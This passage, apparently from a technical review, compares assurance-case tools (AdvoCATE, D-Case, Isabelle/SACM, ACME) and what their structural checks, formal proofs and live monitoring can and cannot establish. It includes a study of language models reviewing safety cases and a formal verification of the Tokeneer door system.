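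Denney and Pai later claimed less, accepting that AdvoCATE's metrics "do not directly address this problem" and calling them preliminary steps. This seems right, because there is no evidence that a case with coverage of 0.9 describes a safer aircraft than one with 0.7. Denney also acknowledged in 2020 that the developers had no experience of evaluating safety cases and needed advice from people who had.

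### What structural checks miss

Other tools have the same difficulty. *Trusta* (2023), a paper on a newer tool, summarises the ten-tool survey by Maksimov, Kokaly and Chechik, *A Survey of Tool-supported Assurance Case Assessment Techniques* (2020), and singles out AdvoCATE for its relatively high degree of automation. It also points out that existing tools can't demonstrate that a claim has been broken down correctly, because assurance cases are mostly natural language. Murugesan and colleagues, who describe CLARISSA's logic rules in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, likewise write that most tools concentrate on structure and leave authors and evaluators to interpret the statements.

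Language models can at least respond to what the sentences mean. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four GSN cases, including one for an infusion pump and one for part of Baidu's self-driving software. The models applied four criteria from the GSN standard, which cover whether the argument can be followed, has the correct structure, is expressed fully and clearly, and stands up to criticism. The experiment used three prompt styles and repeated each combination five times, producing 960 reviews.

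One of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful it was. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 when the prompt contained step-by-step instructions and a worked example, and 2.92 with a plain prompt. Its reviews were most useful on structure, where they scored 1.9 with the fuller prompt, compared with 2.8 to 3.0 on the other three criteria.

Ordinary software needs the least help with checking an argument's structure. All four models overlooked some undeveloped nodes and some duplicate identifiers, which AdvoCATE can list by applying a fixed rule. In the infusion pump case, two goals were labelled G3. One stated that overinfusion was mitigated and had no support, while the other concerned underinfusion and had support. Gemini reported that both lacked evidence.

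The models' criticisms of the content were more interesting. In the Baidu case, the same testing logs supported one goal about design and another about operation. DeepSeek-R1's output included the objection that the logs might not cover both. AdvoCATE's check for nodes with two parents could flag the shared evidence, but it couldn't identify why sharing it might be a problem.

It is hard to tell how reliable such objections are. Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so they could not calculate how many the models found or missed. The models also scored each case for quality, and their agreement on these scores was close to chance. Today's models are much stronger than these four from 2024 and early 2025, so the error rates are probably out of date. A test of newer models would still need cases with known faults.

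### AdvoCATE 2.0 and its use

SCSC lists AdvoCATE 2.0, the current generation of the tool, as an application for creating whole assurance cases and organising the work around them. A single model links the hazard analysis, requirements, arguments, bow tie diagrams and verification results. According to NASA's *AdvoCATE*, a project page from DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, users can record each hazard's causes and consequences, and its level of risk before and after mitigation. DARPA partly funded this work.

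The bow ties can support a calculation of risk. Denney and Pai (2017), in *Technology and Tool Development to Support Safety and Mission Assurance*, multiply the probability of a consequence by its severity. Each path through the diagram has a probability that depends on the initial threat and on how likely the barriers are to fail. If two paths lead to a collision, the probability of a collision is:

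P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term prevents double counting when both paths occur. The program can do this arithmetic, but engineers must supply and justify the probabilities.

Denney and Pai's safety cases have passed regulatory review. In 2013, a NASA science mission called MIZOPEX flew a Sierra drone off the coast of Alaska, using air defence radar to detect other aircraft. The mission needed approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration, and Denney and Pai describe its safety case as the first civil one to be approved. A later case covered tests of a traffic management system for small drones, and they call it the first approved civil case for flying drones beyond the operator's sight in US airspace with ground-based detection. In *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures*, Denney, Pai and Whiteside describe using linked bow ties to assess the risks of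 one such operation with a fleet of small drones.

These approvals are good evidence that the team can produce cases a regulator will accept, but weaker evidence for the software, because Denney and Pai do not separate its contribution from their own expertise. Outside NASA, companies working on aerospace, self-driving cars, medical devices and cybersecurity had requested AdvoCATE by 2020, but NASA does not report how many went on to use it. The developers had also briefed the FAA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by then.

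AdvoCATE does not appear to have a public download. NASA tells prospective users to contact Denney or Pai, and its *AdvoCATE User Guide* gives an email address for support. Denney describes the group's mandate as developing technology for US industry, so organisations elsewhere should ask early whether they are eligible. The most recent dated sign of activity is a set of conference slides from June 2024, *Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE*.

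## D-Case and Isabelle/SACM, which tie arguments to running systems and to proofs

D-Case came out of DEOS, a Japanese research project on dependable operating systems for embedded computers. Its aim was to keep an assurance case valid after deployment, as the system and its surroundings changed. Isabelle/SACM, from the University of York, connects a case to mathematical proofs and rechecks the connections after every edit.

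### Live readings in D-Case

D-Case Editor, the main tool of the DEOS programme run by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), is a GSN editor that works inside the Eclipse programming environment. It adds several kinds of box to GSN, including the Monitor node, which supports a goal with readings from the running system. In the battery example, a laboratory report could show that the cells stayed cool during tests, while a Monitor node would show whether they were staying cool in flight.

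JST's *D-Case Weaver Specification* (2014) explains how monitoring works in D-Case Weaver, the web version of the editor. The team sets up a status server, a program that lists goals and marks each one "normal", "running" or "error". Weaver requests this list at a fixed interval, such as every ten seconds, and colours each goal white, yellow or red accordingly. A goal about battery temperature would turn red soon after the server reported overheating. Engineers have to decide which temperature counts as an error and program that limit into the server.

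Weaver can also run tests from the diagram through DS-Bench, a companion test tool. If the result is satisfactory, Weaver adds a blue evidence node under the goal; otherwise, it adds a red "undeveloped" node. Authors can give each node an expiry date and a responsible person, which helps them manage evidence that goes out of date without any visible failure.

### Typed patterns and the score

D-Case Editor's patterns have typed parameters, which limit the values an author can enter. DEOSC's *D-Case Editor Functional Description* (2012) gives the example "CPU usage is {CPU} or lower", which becomes "CPU usage is 60 or lower" when the author enters 60. A parameter can be text, a whole number, a decimal or a choice from a list, and numbers can have a minimum and a maximum. If a team declared CPU as a whole number from 0 to 100, a type check would reject 600 but accept 95, even if the computer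 became unreliable above 70.

JST's download page, *D-Case Editor*, describes the type checking as a prototype. Matsuno (2014), in *Design and Implementation of GSN Patterns*, gave it a formal basis by defining GSN and its patterns using ideas from functional programming languages. A function in such a language accepts only inputs of the right type, and a GSN pattern can be restricted in the same way.

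The editor also calculates a score for each goal. A goal without subgoals scores 1 if it has evidence and 0 if it doesn't. The score of any other goal G is the weighted average of the scores of its subgoals:

score(G) = (w₁ × score(G₁) + … + wₙ × score(Gₙ)) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

The editor allows only one strategy under a goal, so the original battery diagram would produce an error and a score of zero for G1. Suppose the author removes strategy S2. G2 has evidence and scores 1, while G3 has none and scores 0. With a weight of 2 for G2 and 3 for G3, G1 scores 2/5, or 0.4.

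Authors choose the weights, and any evidence earns the full point, however weak. The formula also counts a Monitor node as evidence whatever its reading, so a goal could score 1 while its monitor reported an error.

### D-Case/Agda: the case as a proof

D-Case/Agda formalises the claims themselves. *Assurance Case as a Proof in a Theory* (Takeyama and Kinoshita, 2012) divides a case into a theory and a proof. The theory models the system using a vocabulary and basic assumptions, and the proof derives the claims from them. Both are written in Agda, a programming language that is also a proof assistant.

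In Agda, a claim is a type, and a proof of the claim is a program of that type. Type checking in an ordinary language stops a programmer from putting text where a number belongs. In Agda, it also rejects any program that doesn't prove the claim it is supposed to prove. A much simplified version of the battery argument could look like this:

```
data FailureMode : Set where
  shortCircuit thermalRunaway : FailureMode

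postulate
  Mitigated : FailureMode → Set
  analysis  : Mitigated shortCircuit

G1 : (m : FailureMode) → Mitigated m
G1 shortCircuit   = analysis
G1 thermalRunaway = ?
```

The first two blocks are the theory, which names two failure modes and assumes, based on the short circuit analysis, that short circuits are mitigated. G1 is the claim that every failure mode is mitigated. The question mark is a gap in the proof, which Agda reports until somebody fills it. If an engineer added a third failure mode, Agda would report that G1 no longer covered every case. AdvoCATE's structural checks couldn't detect that missing case, because its goals are written in ordinary English.

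Agda can't establish that short circuits are mitigated, because the theory assumes they are. But the assumption is explicit and separate from the reasoning, which Takeyama and Kinoshita consider an improvement on GSN and CAE. They also wanted to write objections to a case formally, so that the case could reflect changes in the system, but they only sketched how.

Kinoshita, in *形式アシュランスケースの研究* ("Research on formal assurance cases"), argues that software developers have already solved many of the problems of maintaining a large case. Type checking can test its consistency and trace its links, modules can divide it up, and version control can track its changes. But somebody has to translate the whole argument into Agda, and many of the people who must approve a safety case would struggle to read the result.

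### Who worked on D-Case, and what remains

Yutaka Matsuno, who was at the University of Tokyo, holds the copyright in D-Case Editor. His early description of the tool, *D-Case Editor*, lists consistency checking with a proof assistant as a feature. Kinoshita's group at Kanagawa University has continued the research on formal cases. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) and the DEOS Association have promoted assurance cases there, but it is unclear how many companies adopted these tools.

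D-Case Editor was updated after 2011, the year SCSC gives for its last update. JST offers version 0.9.3, with installation instructions from December 2013 for the Eclipse release of the time. The program is free and open source under the Eclipse Public License. Users will probably need an old copy of Eclipse, and the add-on for managing documents works only with the editor's earlier version 0.8.10.

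Weaver's specification dates from March 2014. D-Case Communicator is a web-based editor whose current state is uncertain. Astah System Safety also supports D-Case and is probably the safer choice for a company that needs a supported product.

### Isabelle/SACM: English claims with checked links

Isabelle/SACM leaves the claims in English and checks how they connect to one another and to formal material. It uses the proof assistant Isabelle, whose documents can hold ordinary text alongside definitions, theorems and proofs. An extension called DOF lets developers define document classes, which are types of entry with set fields and permitted links. Foster and colleagues wrote such classes for the elements of SACM, and a small language for creating them. Part of the battery case would look roughly like this:

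```
Artifact E1 ‹Short circuit analysis›
Claim G2 ‹Short circuits are eliminated›
Claim G3 needsSupport ‹Thermal runaway is acceptably mitigated›
Evidence V1 src ‹{@{Artifact E1}}› tgt ‹{@{Claim G2}}›
  ‹The analysis supports the claim›
```

The expressions beginning with @ are links. Isabelle checks that each link's target exists and is the right kind, so an Evidence entry that cited another claim as support for G2 would produce an error. A sentence can also link to a theorem.

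Isabelle repeats these checks whenever the author edits the document. If the author deleted E1, the entry V1 would fail, and so would any passage that referred to V1. Likewise, when a change to the system model breaks a proof, the parts of the case that cite the proof also fail.

Foster and colleagues claim that a case that passes Isabelle's checks is guaranteed to be well formed, traceable and consistent. Well formed means that its elements have the fields and links that SACM allows. Traceable means that every checked link leads to something that exists. Consistent means only that the parts fit together under these rules, so Isabelle would not detect a contradiction between two English claims. A successful check also does not show that an English claim is true or that it follows from its support.

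### The Tokeneer study

Foster and colleagues tested the method on Tokeneer, a system that controls the door to a secure area. A visitor presents a card, the system checks the certificates on it and usually takes a fingerprint, and the door unlocks once the visitor removes the card. Praxis High Integrity Systems and SPRE had developed Tokeneer with formal methods more than 15 years earlier, and it had passed an independent security evaluation.

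The new Isabelle model has 60 state variables, 38 main operations and 30 invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state. Foster and colleagues used it to prove three of Tokeneer's six security requirements. The hardest was that the door unlocks only for a properly identified user or an administrator with the guard role.

The proof has three steps. The first shows that the system's operations preserve the invariants. For an operation Op and an invariant I, the notation is:

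{I} Op {I}

This means that if I holds before the operation, it also holds afterwards. The second step works backwards from an unlocked door to find what must have been true just before. There are only two possibilities: either the system has approved a user who has removed the card, or an administrator has chosen the override command with a card in place. The last step proves that:

(unlocking condition ∧ invariants) ⇒ (identified user ∨ guard)

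This didn't work with the original specification because some necessary invariants were missing or too weak. For example, no invariant required a user who had reached the last stage to have either a valid fingerprint or a certificate that makes one unnecessary. The original developers knew about such gaps, but thought that filling them would take a long time and add little assurance. Foster and colleagues credit better proof automation for making the work practical now. They don't regard the gaps as an error in the specification.

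The other two proofs concern the door alarm and changes to the configuration data. The requirement for the configuration data is that only a logged-on administrator can change it, but the formal translation states that the data cannot change when no administrator's card is present. A card could be present before anyone has logged on, so a reviewer has to decide whether the translation is close enough.

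The team could not meaningfully prove a fourth requirement, that the door unlocks automatically only around the user's permitted hours. In the original formalisation, the system's internal clock does not advance during the relevant operation, so a condition about time could hold trivially, and a valid proof of it would have been nearly worthless.

In the assurance case, the claim that the formal version of the door requirement is a valid translation has the explicit status "assumed", and people must support it by review. One link in the published code's argument appears to be backwards. It runs from the claim that Tokeneer meets the requirement to the claim that the formal version is provable, but SACM inferences run from premises to conclusions. Isabelle reported no error because both ends of the link are claims, as the rules require.

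D-Case/Agda would be stricter here, accepting a backwards step only if the theory contained a rule that allowed it. Isabelle/SACM omits this check so that authors can combine proofs with test reports, reviews and plain-English explanations, which is a reasonable trade-off for most systems. Its formal evidence is as rigorous as Agda's, but a person still has to check the argument around that evidence carefully.

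Foster and colleagues say the case is incomplete. It covers the specification but not the detailed design or the program code, which would both need further proofs. They also translated the GSN diagrams into Isabelle/SACM by hand, which few safety engineers could do.

### ACME and ACCESS

The York researchers and their collaborators have since automated that translation. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for developing a system around its assurance case, with a prototype graphical editor called ACME. Users draw a GSN diagram, and ACME converts it to Isabelle/SACM, sends the result to an Isabelle server and marks any errors on the diagram.

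ACME also connects evidence to ordinary engineering files. An author can attach a query to a spreadsheet or model, and ACME runs it each time somebody evaluates the case. One example concerns the power supply for a proximity sensor on an underwater vehicle. The query calculates how much of the total failure rate the design protects against:

SPFM = 1 − (rate of unprotected dangerous faults) / (total failure rate of safety-related parts)

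In the example spreadsheet, the unprotected faults add up to 8.5 failures per billion hours out of a total of 129. The result is 1 − 8.5/129, or 0.93, which passes the target of 0.9. An inductor contributes 4.5 to the unprotected figure and 15 to the total. If new data raised these to 12 and 40, the result would fall just below 0.9 and ACME would flag the evidence. ASCE's checksum would show only that the spreadsheet had changed. But ACME's check depends on the failure rates and the query being right. Queries are easy to get wrong. In one published example, the text describes transitions t4, t5 and t6 in the vehicle's control model, while the code looks up t4, t6 and t7.

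Like D-Case, ACME can evaluate a case while the system runs. In the underwater study, it checked every 50 milliseconds whether sensor readings were within set ranges, and a reading outside them made that part of the argument invalid. The readings came from a simulation because the vehicle was not ready for trials. A range check would miss a sensor stuck on a plausible value.

Wei and colleagues compared working times by having three engineers, each with a different set of tools, develop the same two subsystems:

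| Subsystem | Text documents only | Modelling tools without ACME | ACME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | 505 minutes | 262 minutes | 87 minutes |
| Navigation unit | 1,143 minutes | 502 minutes | 105 minutes |

The gaps are large, and the engineer with text documents did not attempt the steps for live evaluation. But only one engineer used each method, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tools from the ability of the engineers. It also measured time rather than the quality of the cases.

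ACME evaluated the largest real set of models, with 5,689 elements, in 4.1 seconds. It ran out of memory on an artificial set of about 569 million elements, far more than most projects need.

### From requirements to evidence for robots

The most recent York work automates more of the steps from a requirement to a proof. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, start from a model of the robot's software in RoboChart, a diagram language with formal semantics. An engineer rewrites each requirement by filling in a sentence template. Software then turns the sentence into a formal property, passes it to a suitable verification tool and adds the result to the assurance case as evidence. The three verification tools are Isabelle; FDR, which explores the possible behaviour of a model; and PRISM, which handles probabilities.

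Only the first step is manual. If the model changes but the requirements don't, the software can produce new evidence without help. Engineers need to know the names of the model's parts, but not the mathematical languages that the verification tools use.

The manual step is also where meaning can get lost. One example is a robot that searches for dangerous gas. The requirement that it must drop a flag when it detects gas becomes:

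```
When sys::stop.in occurs,
sys::flag.out shall also be seen.
```

Here the "stop" signal stands for the detection of gas. FDR can check that the flag follows the signal in the model, but not that the robot's sensor recognises the gas. Another requirement is that the robot record an obstacle's location within one time unit. The formal version requires the robot to read its odometer within that time. An odometer measures distance travelled, which doesn't give a location unless the robot also knows its route. The verification tool would report success either way, so an engineer has to compare the requirement with its formal version before relying on the result.
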